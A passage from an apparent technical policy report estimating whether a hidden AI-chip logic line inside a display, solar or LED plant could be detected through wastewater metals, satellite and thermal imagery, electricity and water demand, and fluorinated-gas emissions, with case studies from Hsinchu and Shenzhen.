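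The stream carried an estimated 23.5 tonnes of tungsten a year to the sea. That may be too high. At the rate Hsinchu Science Park discharges water, a constant concentration of 400 micrograms per litre would release only about 15 tonnes of dissolved tungsten a year, although particles could account for some of the difference. The contrast with ordinary rivers is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of several. Finding tungsten still wouldn't show that a plant made processors, because memory and older logic fabs use it too.

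Huang (2019), in *Identification of Different Sources of Wastewater from Semiconductor Industry*, looked for subtler evidence along the Keya and its tributaries. Rare earth elements normally occur in a regular pattern, but waste water from the park had more cerium than expected from that pattern, while the other water had slightly less. The extra cerium probably comes from cerium oxide, an abrasive that chipmakers use to polish insulating layers, though glassmakers use it too. Some of the park's waste water also had extra gadolinium, which in many cities comes from hospital scans and reaches rivers through sewage.

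Huang's study combined its measurements to separate the samples into upstream water and two kinds of wastewater from the park. This is encouraging because it means treatment and mixing had not erased every difference. The study did not match either kind of wastewater to a product or a company.

Gallium and indium are stronger signs of LED, radio-chip and display plants than of processor fabs. Liu (2017), in *Determination of Gallium and Indium in Food and Environmental Matrixes*, found more of both metals in the Keya's water and sediment below the park's outfall than above it, and up to 79.7 nanograms of gallium per gram in shellfish. Oysters and clams filter large volumes of water and could provide a long-term record of pollution, but the ones in this study came from local shops and might have grown elsewhere.

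### Molybdenum in groundwater

Molybdenum, which display makers etch away along with aluminium, provides the clearest evidence that water samples can distinguish products. *Groundwater Molybdenum from Emerging Industries in Taiwan* (Tsai, Chang and colleagues, 2015) compiles figures from government surveys of waste water and surface water, shown here in micrograms per litre.

| Water | Molybdenum |
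|---|---|
| Waste water from chip plants | Undetectable to 12 |
| Waste water from LED plants | Undetectable to 62 |
| Waste water from LCD plants | 84 to 1,910 |
| Surface water receiving plant discharges | 186 to 200 |
| Background surface water | 0.8 |

The lowest figure for an LCD plant is seven times the highest for a chip plant. In the science park in southern Taiwan, LCD plants accounted for up to 99.5% of the molybdenum.

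Some of the molybdenum reached the groundwater. Between 2008 and 2014, the researchers took 295 samples from wells in three industrial parks and 242 from wells elsewhere. With a detection limit of 1 microgram per litre, they found molybdenum in 127 of the samples from the parks (43%) but in only 4 of the others. Most of the high concentrations were downstream of one LCD factory.

The averages understate this pattern. The mean was 5.8 micrograms per litre inside the parks and 2.2 outside, but most of the outside mean comes from a single well sample of 456 micrograms per litre, the highest value in the survey. A verifier who relied on one contaminated well could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

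Treatment can also remove the difference between waste water from plants that make different products. After one treatment process, waste water from display and other optoelectronics plants contained 0.9 to 33 micrograms per litre, which overlaps with the range for chip plants. Finding molybdenum at a known display plant would only confirm that it made displays.

Groundwater is a poor place to look for a new production line because it moves slowly and metals can remain in it for years after a leak. A well sample cannot show whether a nearby plant started using a metal last month or spilled some ten years ago. Chen (2006), in *Gallium, Indium, and Arsenic Pollution of Groundwater from a Semiconductor Manufacturing Area*, reported three metals that could come from making gallium arsenide and indium compounds, but arsenic also occurs naturally in some of Taiwan's groundwater.

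### A single plant's outfall

The Hsinchu metals are hard to trace to a source, mainly because a shared treatment plant mixes waste water from chip, LED and other companies before anyone outside can sample it. The Hsinchu Science Park Administration (2022) publishes water-quality data for the sewage plants at five of its parks, but the figures describe each park's discharge, not what any one company sent to the plant.

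Tungsten from a hidden line would be easier to detect if the plant had its own outfall. A line with 1,000 wafer starts per month would produce about 13 grams of tungsten waste a day if it polished 0.4 grams off each wafer, roughly the amount in one film 300 nanometres thick. In a discharge as large as the Hsinchu park's, that would add 0.1 micrograms per litre to water that might already contain hundreds. In the 3.5 million gallons of waste water a day once expected from Foxconn's Wisconsin plant, the same 13 grams would come to 1 microgram per litre, at least ten times the average for rivers.

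A tungsten result would be stronger if a verifier also sampled the plant's incoming water on the same day, since city water can contain some tungsten. Finding cobalt or azoles used in copper polishing in the same sample as the tungsten would strengthen it further. Tungsten would be weaker evidence at an LED plant because some LED contacts contain it.

A small line might store its polishing waste and release it once a week, so a water sample taken on another day would contain nothing unusual. An automatic sampler that collects water every hour would be more likely to catch the release. Sampling sediment and sludge would also help, because some tungsten sticks to particles and remains after the water has flowed away.

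An operator who expected sampling could defeat these methods by keeping the polishing waste separate. A line of this size would produce so little that the operator could treat it in a few tanks or truck it away, and ion-exchange resin can remove dissolved tungsten. A clean sample would therefore not show that a plant had no logic line.

Sampling may also be difficult. For plants on a city sewer, such as Silfab's and Intel's, the last place to sample the wastewater before it mixes with household sewage is usually a manhole just outside the site. A foreign verifier would need the city's permission to open it.

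## Satellite images, heat and power demand: the Huawei-linked fabs in Shenzhen

Satellites can photograph a factory without permission from its owner or the government. The best-known attempt to identify suspected chip plants this way involves a group of new fabs in Shenzhen, in southern China, that many outsiders believe Huawei controls. The images show the buildings clearly, but most of what outsiders believe about the fabs came from other sources.

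### How outsiders identified the Shenzhen fabs

The United States put Huawei on its export control list in 2019, and the company has had trouble buying advanced chips since. *Huawei accused of using affiliates to skirt US chip sanctions* (Wood, 2023) reports that in August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association warned its members, in a presentation that reached Bloomberg, that Huawei was secretly involved in building chip plants. The association claimed that Huawei had acquired at least two plants, was building three others and was receiving an estimated $30 billion from the state (*Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns*, Business Recorder, 2023).

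Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* names five plants in the network, none of which was expected to make advanced processors. Pensun would make older logic chips, Fujian Jinhua and SwaySure would make memory, PXW would make image sensors and radio chips, and Si'En would make microcontrollers and power chips.

The US government made a similar link in December 2024, five months before any newspaper published images. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) restricted exports to SwaySure, Si'En and the toolmaker SiCarrier, citing a significant risk that they would help Huawei support Chinese production of advanced chips. This may not be independent confirmation, because most of the firms that Washington had considered for sanctions were already in the association's presentation, according to the South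 China Morning Post's *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei’s secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network*.

In May 2025, the Financial Times compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025 of Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen, where three large plants had been built next to each other. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the newspaper also relied on site visits and sources close to the manufacturers. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) reports the newspaper's conclusion that Huawei had one plant, for 7-nanometre phone and AI processors, while SiCarrier and SwaySure ran the other two.

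The images could show where the plants stood, how big they were and how fast they had grown since 2022. The operators' names, the 7-nanometre process and the plan to use untested Chinese machines must have come from people or documents. Reports on whether the plants were running also depended on such sources, and they differ. heise online describes Huawei's plant as already operating, whereas The Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* describes facilities in a testing phase, at least a year from full operation.

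Company records didn't establish who was in charge. *China's Chip cities* (Stokols, 2026) found that the Chinese corporate registry lists a city-owned investment group as SiCarrier's only owner. But the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" among SiCarrier's aliases. Huawei denied any connection with SiCarrier or SwaySure.

Other sources then disputed which company each building belonged to. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, report that the plant the Financial Times attributed to Huawei was probably SwaySure's. The Elec, a South Korean outlet, concluded from its own reading of satellite images that SwaySure ran three fabs, one of them reportedly equipped only with SiCarrier's machines. The disagreement matters a lot for an AI agreement, because SwaySure makes memory and the Huawei plant was supposed to make AI processors. Both readings start from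 images of the same district, and memory and logic fabs need much the same building.

Claims about what the fabs can make have also changed. Tsai and Li report that at least five of 11 alleged Huawei fabs can make chips below 7 nanometres, including plants at Pensun, PXW and Si'En that the 2023 accounts linked to much simpler products. Either the plans changed or one set of sources was wrong, and rooftop images can't show which. The dispute was still open in July 2026, when TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* reported that Huawei still denied running the network and relied on SMIC, a Chinese contract manufacturer, for its processors. That month, Li's *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (2026) described another state-backed memory plant in Shenzhen, which Huawei was reportedly building with SwaySure.

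These plants were much easier to find than a line hidden inside a host plant would be, since a hidden line might need no new building. They were new buildings on cleared land, and nobody doubted that they were for the chip industry.

### Utility equipment visible from above

The equipment around a factory gives a rough idea of its size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how cooling and power equipment looks in images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less. The paper covers only data centres, so the comparison in the last column below is an inference from what each kind of factory uses.

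| Feature | Appearance from above | Difference among logic, display, solar and LED plants |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Clusters of large round fan openings | Mainly the number, which depends on the heat load |
| Chiller yards | Boxes, some with grids of small fans | Mainly the number; large plants often keep chillers indoors |
| Substations | Transformers, steel frames and incoming lines | Mainly the capacity |
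| Gas plants | A tall insulated column beside tanks and compressors | Nitrogen plants are common at large logic and display sites; some large LED plants make hydrogen |
| Tank farms | Upright or horizontal tanks and parked gas trailers | Solar plants need large acid tanks and silane trailers; LED plants need bulk ammonia and hydrogen |
| Exhaust stacks | Round openings and ducts, mostly on the roof | Little, because all four use scrubbers |
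| Wastewater basins | Open tanks, unless the plant covers them | Mainly the size; the contents are not visible |

Gas plants and tank farms are the most informative features, but they are more useful for identifying the host plant than for finding a logic line inside it. An upright white tank could hold nitrogen, oxygen or argon, and a hydrogen trailer can look much like a silane trailer. The gases that would distinguish a small logic line, such as the heavier fluorocarbons, arrive in cylinders that can be stored indoors.

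Some features are easy to miss or misread in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists notes that substations in hot, dry countries may be inside buildings, and that the small fans on air-cooled chillers are generally visible only in images with pixels smaller than 30 centimetres. Backup generators look like rows of thin boxes without fans. Fabs, display plants and data centres all have reason to install them because a power cut can ruin work in progress.

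Comparing images over time is more promising than interpreting a single image. A new transformer, another row of fans or a new concrete pad for tanks would show that a plant had expanded. If its owner had announced no new production, a verifier would have a reason to ask questions. But display and solar makers often add and replace lines, so many such changes would be innocent.

### Detecting heat: the enrichment-plant method

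Heat can show whether a plant is running. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, studied whether civilian satellites could confirm that governments had stopped making nuclear weapon material. They included gaseous-diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by pumping a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The compressors use a lot of electricity and release nearly all of it as heat.

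Cooling-tower plumes offer the simplest evidence. Air leaves a wet tower almost saturated with water, and as it cools, droplets form a cloud that is visible in images with one-metre pixels. For one large reactor tower on a 20°C day, Zhang and von Hippel calculated a visible plume 20 to 200 metres long at 50% humidity and 50 to 500 metres at 80%, depending on air turbulence. Dry air can nearly eliminate the plume, so they expected plumes to be hard to detect at Israel's desert reactor at Dimona. An operator could also thin the plume by mixing outside air into the tower, but this would reduce cooling capacity.

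Images of plumes from cooling towers might have helped in Guanlan as evidence that a plant was running, but they could not have shown whether it made processors or memory.

Roof temperature is the other clue. Thermal cameras measure infrared radiation at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, which passes through the atmosphere. Near room temperature, a surface 1°C warmer than its surroundings radiates about 6 extra watts per square metre. The cameras available in 2000 could detect temperature differences of 0.2 to 1°C, but each pixel covered an area 60 to 120 metres across.

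The results depended on the size of the building as well as on the heat:

| Plant | Power | Power per m² of building | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, United States (diffusion) | About 1,000 MW | 2,600 W | Roofs clearly warm in one image, fainter in another |
| Lanzhou, China (diffusion) | 86 MW at full capacity | 2,400 W | Not visible in 1989, when it may have been shut |
| Almelo, Netherlands (centrifuges) | Roughly 2 to 7 MW | 150–460 W | No convincing signal |

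The Lanzhou building is 60 metres wide, too narrow to fill a 120-metre pixel, so the camera averaged its roof with the colder ground beside it. Zhang and von Hippel thought the newer cameras of the time would detect such a plant under most conditions. They thought those cameras could not detect Pakistan's much smaller centrifuge plant at Kahuta.

### Would a 10 to 50 megawatt line show?

A logic line would hardly warm the roof. The gas in a diffusion plant is typically above 70°C, and at Portsmouth fans blew hot air out through the roof. A fab keeps its clean room near 22°C and carries the heat away in chilled water. The heat passing through the roof depends on how warm the air beneath it is, not directly on how much power the machines use. Suppose a new line made the space under its section of roof 5°C warmer, that the roof let through 0.3 watts per square metre for each degree, and that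 wind and radiation removed 15 watts per square metre for each degree of warming outside. The outer surface would then warm by

(5 × 0.3) / 15 = 0.1°C.

That is half the minimum that the study's most sensitive camera could detect, even if the line filled a whole pixel. New roofing could have a larger effect. Zhang and von Hippel calculated that a 1.3% difference in how well two surfaces emit infrared looks like a temperature difference of one degree.

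The cooling towers are a better target because nearly all the heat ends up there. For an object smaller than a pixel, detection requires

*A* × *T* ≥ *P* × *d*,

where *A* is the area of the warm object, *T* is how much warmer it is than its surroundings, *P* is the ground area of the pixel and *d* is the smallest difference the camera can detect. For ASTER, the most sensitive camera in the study, the right-hand side is about 1,600 square metres times degrees.

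The next estimate uses two of Zhang and von Hippel's figures for a reactor tower, which releases 0.3 megawatts of heat per square metre of opening and warms the air passing through it by 14.5°C. Factory towers use fans, and their figures would differ somewhat. The estimate also assumes a host plant of 200 megawatts and includes only the cloud at the tower openings.

| Heat source | Tower opening | Area times temperature difference |
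|---|---|---|
| Host plant, 200 MW | 670 m² | 9,700 |
| Extra from a 10 MW line | 33 m² | 480 |
| Extra from a 50 MW line | 170 m² | 2,400 |

ASTER could not detect the heat from a 10-megawatt line even if the line stood alone. A 50-megawatt line would be above the detection limit, but it would have to be recognised as a 25% increase in a signal that varies far more with the weather. In the plume calculations above, weather alone changes the length of the cloud from 20 to 500 metres.

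Averaging many images would help, but slowly. If each image gave the plant's heat output to within 50%, with independent errors, finding a 25% rise with reasonable confidence would take about 32 clear images before the change and 32 after. At one image every 16 days, the schedule of the Landsat satellites in the study, collecting them would take about 17 months on each side. Finding the 5% rise from a 10-megawatt line would take 800 images on each side, or 35 years, and the host's own production would have to stay constant throughout.

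Sharper cameras would solve only part of the problem. Zhang and von Hippel estimated that the optics of a one-metre satellite could produce thermal images with 20-metre pixels. At ASTER's sensitivity, such a camera would need a signal of only 80, so it could easily detect the towers for a separate 10-megawatt plant. It might also show which cells of a host's cooling tower were running. But the number of cells running would still vary from day to day with the host's own needs.

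Ordinary photographs might be more useful. On the same assumptions, an extra 10 megawatts would require one more fan opening about 6.5 metres across, and 50 megawatts would require five. Images with 50-centimetre pixels would show new openings, but the plant might not need to build them, because large plants usually keep spare cooling capacity for hot days and repairs.

An operator beside a river could avoid the towers. Zhang and von Hippel describe how a long underwater pipe with many holes could mix hot water into the river until the surface was no longer detectably warmer. Scaled down, their figures imply that hiding 50 megawatts from ASTER would take a flow of about 60 cubic metres a second, assuming perfect mixing.

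### What electricity demand can show

A meter would measure the added load far more precisely than a thermal camera. An increase of 10 megawatts at a 200-megawatt plant would be easy to see in monthly bills. The utility would still not know the cause, because another display line, a new chiller or a busier year could produce the same increase.

The pattern of demand through the day helps even less, because logic, display, solar and LED plants all normally run around the clock. If a host plant's load varied between 190 and 210 megawatts, its lowest load would be 90.5% of its highest. Adding a steady 10-megawatt logic line would raise that ratio to 90.9%, and a 50-megawatt line would raise it to 92.3%.

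A flat load can therefore rule out an office or a shopping centre, but not the many other sites with steady demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, the largest of which could draw 500 megawatts.

Electricity records would be more useful when the host stopped production. Suppose a display maker idled its 200-megawatt plant during a slump and still needed half the power to keep the clean rooms usable. With a 10-megawatt logic line running, the site would draw 110 megawatts instead of 100, and with a 50-megawatt line it would draw 150. An extra 50 megawatts would be hard to explain as normal idling, but an extra 10 could easily be an error in the estimate of what an idle plant needs.

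An operator could keep the extra load off the utility's records by generating power on site, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider relatively straightforward at any scale. However, the exhaust stacks of large gas turbines appear as circles in satellite images. Electricity records and images are therefore more useful together, but a verifier can get the records only if the utility or somebody inside it cooperates.

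### Why the 10-megawatt result for data centres transfers poorly

In their research on hidden data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program by Joshua Clymer for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts. It missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are weak evidence of a sharp cutoff, because a method that found half of all small data centres would miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis. They also assume that nobody tried to hide the building, and they do not rule out actively concealed data centres of roughly 10 to 100 megawatts.

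The mismatch between a data centre's cooling equipment and its floor area is a more general reason to expect a limit near 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. At 1 megawatt, the operator can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, all the equipment fits in a 12-metre container.

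A logic line inside a display plant would not show that mismatch. Foxconn's original Wisconsin plan had about 1.7 million square metres of floor and a forecast load of 200 megawatts, or 118 watts per square metre. Adding a 10-megawatt logic line would raise the average to 124 watts, and a 50-megawatt line would raise it to 147, compared with 5,000 in the data centre. Cooling towers, a substation and gas tanks would all be normal at a display plant. A program trained to find data centres would have nothing unusual to detect, and one trained to find fabs would probably flag the plant whether or not it contained a logic line.

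Even for large, openly built sites, satellite images work best alongside documents. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used images and public sources to estimate that a campus in Inner Mongolia had capacity for up to 286 megawatts of AI computing equipment. The images showed that data centres had replaced villages, but the evidence that much of the campus was for AI came from Huawei's own documents about its servers. The operator of a hidden logic line would have good reason not to publish such documents.

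## How much a logic line would change a larger plant's footprint

A logic line would be hardest to detect from outside in a large display plant, because the plant already uses so much of what the line needs. The estimates below add logic lines of 1,000, 10,000 and 40,000 wafer starts per month to a Gen 10.5 display plant that processes 120,000 sheets a month, or 14.3 million square metres of transistor glass a year.

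BOE runs a display plant of exactly this size in Wuhan and, according to Yicai Global's *China's BOE to Spend USD583.7 Million to Expand 10.5-Gen LCD Panel Output*, another with the same capacity in Hefei. The Wuhan plant discharges up to about 35,000 cubic metres of waste water a day, according to its environmental emergency plan, *武汉京东方光电科技有限公司突发环境事件应急预案*. That is nearly three times the discharge implied by Foxconn's forecasts for Wisconsin. BOE may recycle less water, and its figure is a peak while Foxconn's is an average.

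The host plant in these estimates has an electrical load of 200 megawatts, Foxconn's initial figure. Its processes and cooling use about 89,000 cubic metres of water a day, including recycled water. It draws between 22,000 and 44,500 cubic metres a day from outside the plant. The lower figure is Foxconn's forecast, and the upper is BOE's peak discharge plus Foxconn's forecast evaporation.

### AI chips from each line

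The largest AI processors cover about 800 square millimetres, and about 65 of them fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. If half worked, each wafer would yield roughly 30 usable chips, and a line with 1,000 wafer starts per month would make about 360,000 a year. The larger lines would make 3.6 million and 14.4 million.

The yield estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. A new line with untested machines might get only 10 good chips from a wafer, while an experienced manufacturer might get 50. The operator would also need a source of memory and packaging for the chips. But even at 10 chips a wafer, the smallest line would make 120,000 a year, enough for a very large data centre. A verifier therefore cannot ignore a line just because it is small compared with its host plant.

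### Water, power and cooling

In 2025 TSMC used 34.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 153.3 litres of supplied water per patterned layer on each wafer, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*. With 80 layers, a plausible number for a 7- or 5-nanometre processor, a wafer would need about 2,800 kilowatt-hours and 12 cubic metres of water. The electricity figure is about a third lower than the 4,300 kilowatt-hours calculated earlier from the Arizona forecasts, which supports the suspicion that the forecasts were too high or that the first Arizona fab can make more than 20,000 wafers a month. But TSMC's average includes older processes, which may need less power per layer, so the table uses both figures.

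The water estimate is a range because it is unclear whether TSMC's first Arizona fab uses 4.75 million gallons a day in total or draws that much from the city. Axios reports it as total use, with 65% recycled, which would mean the city supplies only about 1.7 million gallons. If the city supplies the full 4.75 million, as NIST's figures suggest, gross use could be close to 14 million. TSMC's company-wide averages for supplied and gross water both fall between the corresponding Arizona figures.

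| Added by the line | 1,000 wafer starts per month | 10,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (MW) | 4–6 | 38–60 | 150–240 |
| Share of host's electricity | 2–3% | 19–30% | 76–119% |
| Gross water (m³ a day) | 900–2,600 | 9,000–26,000 | 36,000–103,000 |
| Share of host's gross water | 1–3% | 10–29% | 40–116% |
| Supplied water (m³ a day) | 300–900 | 3,000–9,000 | 13,000–36,000 |
| Share of host's supply | 1–4% | 7–41% | 28–164% |
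| Extra cooling-tower fans | 1 or none | 4–6 | 15–24 |

The cooling load rises by about the same percentage as the electrical load. The fan counts assume openings 6.5 metres across, as in the satellite estimates.

The largest line would roughly double the site's electrical load and need its own substation. It would be a full-sized fab next to a display plant, and anyone monitoring power lines or construction could find it. The smallest line would add less load than a single large chiller plant might. The 10,000-wafer line is the difficult case because the increase would be large but could have many other explanations.

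### Fluorinated gases

The next table shows emissions assuming no abatement, calculated by multiplying the emission factors from Beu and colleagues by the area of glass or silicon. A line with 10,000 wafer starts per month processes 8,480 square metres of silicon a year, about 0.06% of the host plant's glass area.

| Gas | Host (tonnes a year) | Added by 1,000 wafer starts per month | Added by 10,000 | Added by 40,000 |
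|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF6 | 59 | 0.04 (0.1%) | 0.42 (0.7%) | 1.7 (3%) |
| N2O | 243 | 0.86 (0.4%) | 8.6 (4%) | 34 (14%) |
| NF3 | 18.4 | 0.13 (0.7%) | 1.3 (7%) | 5.1 (28%) |
| CF4 | 9.3 | 0.31 (3%) | 3.1 (33%) | 12.2 (132%) |
| c-C4F8 | 0.014 | 0.008 (59%) | 0.085 (590%) | 0.34 (2,400%) |
| CHF3 | 0.034 | 0.042 (120%) | 0.42 (1,200%) | 1.7 (5,000%) |
| C2F6 | No factor | 0.10 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Fluorinated cooling liquids | 1.4 | 0.14 (10%) | 1.4 (100%) | 5.8 (400%) |

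The gases a display plant releases in the largest amounts are the least useful for detecting a logic line. Even a line with 40,000 wafer starts per month would barely change SF6 emissions. A line with only 1,000 would more than double CHF3 emissions, although the amount involved is just 42 kilograms a year.

The C2F6 estimate is probably too high for a modern line, because the factors cover older fabs that cleaned their chambers with it. A 10,000-wafer line that bought no C2F6 would still emit a few tenths of a tonne of it as a by-product of its other gases.

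Abatement changes the percentages only if it removes different shares of a gas from the line's exhaust and the host's. If the same equipment treated all the exhaust, CF4 would still rise by a third. But a new logic line would probably have better abatement than an old host. TSMC fits abatement to every new tool that emits fluorinated gases and reports a company-wide abatement rate of 96%. With the IPCC's default destruction rates on the line and no abatement on the host, a 10,000-wafer line would add 4% to CF4, 0.3% to NF3 and 25% to CHF3, though the CHF3 increase would be only 8 kilograms a year.

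The host's own emissions are just as uncertain. The IPCC factors give 77 tonnes of NF3 and SF6 combined, 15 times the 5.6 tons that Wright gives for Foxconn's Wisconsin plant. If the host's emissions were as low as Foxconn's, adding an untreated 10,000-wafer line would raise NF3 emissions by about 45% and SF6 emissions by 19%. With default abatement on the line, the increases would be 2% and 0.7%.

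The 33% increase in CF4, which looks like one of the better clues in the table, depends on how the display maker cleans its chambers and burns its exhaust. If the host's burners turned fluorine from NF3 into CF4 at the IPCC's default rate, the host would release about 65 tonnes of CF4 a year instead of 9, and the untreated line's 3.1 tonnes would add only 5%.

### Normal variation

Factories rarely run at a constant rate. Beu and colleagues report that display fabs ran at between 76% and 91% of capacity in 2016. A rise from the lowest rate to the highest increases output by 20%, and gas use should rise by about as much. Electricity use would rise less, because fans and chillers run whether or not there is glass to process. If half the load were fixed, electricity use would rise by about 9%, roughly three times the increase from the smallest logic line.

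In chipmaking, electricity use can follow production only loosely. TSMC's figures imply that its output, measured in wafer layers, fell by about a quarter between 2022 and 2023, while its electricity use rose by 10% and its water intake fell by only 3%. New fabs probably explain part of the difference. In 2025, seven sites that were mostly still qualifying their processes took about 20% of TSMC's tap water. In its *2024 Annual Report*, TSMC also blamed unstable capacity utilisation in early 2024 for missing its target for water per unit of product.

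Individual fabs vary much more over longer periods. TSMC's *Alliance for Water Stewardship (AWS) Report* compares each fab's water use per wafer layer in 2025 with that in its base year, usually the first year of mass production. One fab had cut its use per layer by 65%, and another had increased it by 51%. A verifier who assumed a fixed amount of water per unit of output would soon be wrong.

A change in the recycling rate can hide or mimic the water demand of a fairly large logic line. Foxconn planned to recycle 85% of the 21 million gallons of purified water it would use each day. If a fault or a change of policy reduced that to 80%, the plant would need another 1.05 million gallons (about 4,000 cubic metres) a day from outside. That is 18% of Foxconn's forecast supply and within the range of water use for a logic line with 10,000 wafer starts per month.

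Meter error matters less, because a good electricity meter is accurate to well under 1%, which is enough to measure an extra 4 megawatts. Monthly totals still need adjusting for the length of the month, since January has 11% more days than a 28-day February.

Fluorinated gases are harder to measure. For 300-millimetre wafers, Beu and colleagues put the uncertainty in the unreacted share at 60% for CF4, 120% for CHF3, 140% for SF6 and 200% for NF3 used inside the chamber, all at the 95% confidence level. They had too little data to calculate an uncertainty for displays. These errors matter most when a verifier compares a calculated total with a measured one, and they partly cancel when a plant uses the same factor every year. Measurements at one site can be much more precise, because emissions from a single recipe typically vary by less than 5% from wafer to wafer.

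Dividing the host's normal variation by the amount each wafer start adds gives the smallest line that would stand out:

| Measurement | Assumed normal variation | Smallest line that exceeds it (wafer starts per month) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 9% | 3,000–5,000 |
| Supplied water | 18% | 4,000–25,000 |
| CF4, no abatement | 20% | 6,000 |
| NF3, no abatement | 20% | 29,000 |
| SF6, no abatement | 20% | 280,000 |

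The last figure is larger than any logic fab, so SF6 totals are useless for this purpose.

A long record would make it easier to detect a logic line from the host plant's electricity use. If the host's average load varied randomly by 5% from month to month, comparing the year before a change with the year after would reduce the error to about 2%. The smallest line would increase the load by 2 to 3%, which is still close to that error. In practice the error would be larger, because demand for panels rises and falls over several months or years and so averages out less.

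### A logic line compared with an ordinary expansion

An unusual increase in power or water use would lead a verifier to ask what had changed, and the host might have a good answer, such as an expansion of its display production. In March 2021 BOE announced that it would spend 3.775 billion yuan on enlarging its Wuhan plant, according to Metal News' *BOE plans to expand the TFT-LCD production line* (2021). BOE had reserved space for another 25,000 sheets a month when it built the factory, so such an expansion might need no new building.

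The next table scales the host's figures to 25,000 sheets and compares them with a 10,000-wafer logic line.

| Increase | 25,000 more sheets a month | 10,000 wafer starts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 42 MW | 38–60 MW |
| Supplied water | 4,600–9,300 m³ a day | 3,000–9,000 m³ a day |
| SF6, no abatement | 12 tonnes a year | 0.4 tonnes |
| NF3, no abatement | 3.8 tonnes a year | 1.3 tonnes |
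| CF4, no abatement | 1.9 tonnes a year | 3.1 tonnes |
| CHF3, no abatement | 7 kg a year | 420 kg |

A utility could not tell these two projects apart by size, but somebody who also had the plant's gas records might. A display expansion should raise SF6 and NF3 use by about a fifth, along with purchases of glass, developer and stripper. If power use rose by a fifth while these stayed flat, the company would have installed something other than a display line. It could be a data centre or a new chiller plant, so the mismatch would justify an inspection but not identify a logic line.

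### Purchases and metals

Gas purchases, unlike emissions, are not reduced by abatement. Dividing the semiconductor emission factor for each gas by the share that normally passes through unreacted gives a rough upper limit on what a line would buy. For 1,000 wafer starts per month, the limit is about 90 kilograms of CHF3, 65 of c-C4F8 and 17 of C4F6 a year. Actual purchases would be somewhat lower because some of the emissions are by-products of other gases.

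These are only a few cylinders of each gas, but a supplier would normally record every one. The display factors for CHF3 and c-C4F8 are slightly above zero, so some display makers probably buy a little of both. C4F6 would be more unusual. Tungsten hexafluoride and the small arsine cylinders used for ion implantation would also be hard to explain at an LCD plant.

The logic line would buy at most about 6 tonnes of NF3 a year, compared with roughly 600 at a host plant that cleaned all its chambers with remote plasma. Silane purchases would rise by about 0.03%. A supplier that looked only at the largest accounts would not notice the line.

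A logic line would also add little metal to the waste water. A line with 10,000 wafer starts per month might polish and etch away about 2 kilograms of copper a day, assuming 15 wiring layers and 0.7 micrometres of copper removed from each. That is under 1% of the 300 kilograms a day estimated for a display plant with copper wiring.

Tungsten would stand out much more. If all the tungsten waste were released in BOE's maximum discharge, the three lines would add about 0.4, 4 and 15 micrograms per litre, compared with an average of less than 0.1 in rivers. A laboratory could measure even the smallest increase. These are upper limits, because treatment removes some of the metal.

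The larger plant's own instruments would not be set up to detect a logic line. BOE continuously monitors its outfall for flow, acidity, organic matter, ammonia, fluoride, phosphate, copper and zinc. TSMC's main index of water pollution also covers cobalt, arsenic and boron. The lists differ partly because the companies face different rules, but the comparison suggests that adding tungsten and cobalt tests to an existing sampling point would be a useful and inexpensive check. A verifier who could do this would learn much more than from another year of copper readings.

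### Solar and LED hosts

A solar plant making 10 gigawatts of cells a year has far less spare power than a display plant, and an LED plant has even less. The next table uses the electrical loads estimated earlier.

| Host | Host's load | Added by 1,000 wafer starts per month | Added by 10,000 | Added by 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen 10.5 display | 200 MW | 2–3% | 19–30% | 76–119% |
| Solar, 10 gigawatts | 68 MW | 6–9% | 56–88% | 220–350% |
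| LED, Kulim's first phase as planned | 20 MW | 19–30% | 190–300% | 760–1,190% |
| LED, 50 reactors | 5 MW | 76–119% | 760–1,190% | 3,000–4,800% |

With the same 9% variation in load, the smallest logic line that would stand out would start 1,000 to 1,600 wafers per month at the solar plant, 300 to 500 at Kulim and about 100 at the smaller LED plant. Electricity records alone could therefore rule out a useful logic line at most LED plants, if they did not generate their own power and had not recently expanded.

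Water would be less helpful for detecting a logic line at the solar plant. A 1,000-wafer line would increase the plant's waste water by about 1 to 3%, and a 10,000-wafer line by 14 to 33%. Solar plants normally run at 77 to 92% of capacity, according to Beu and colleagues, so ordinary variation would hide the smaller increase.

Whether gas use would reveal a logic line at a solar plant depends on the plant's age. A modern plant that etches its cells in liquid might release no CF4, NF3 or CHF3, so any regular purchase of these gases would be worth asking about. At a plant that still used the old dry process, a 10,000-wafer line would add only 1.5% to the CF4. CHF3, tungsten hexafluoride and photolithography chemicals would be suspicious at either plant.

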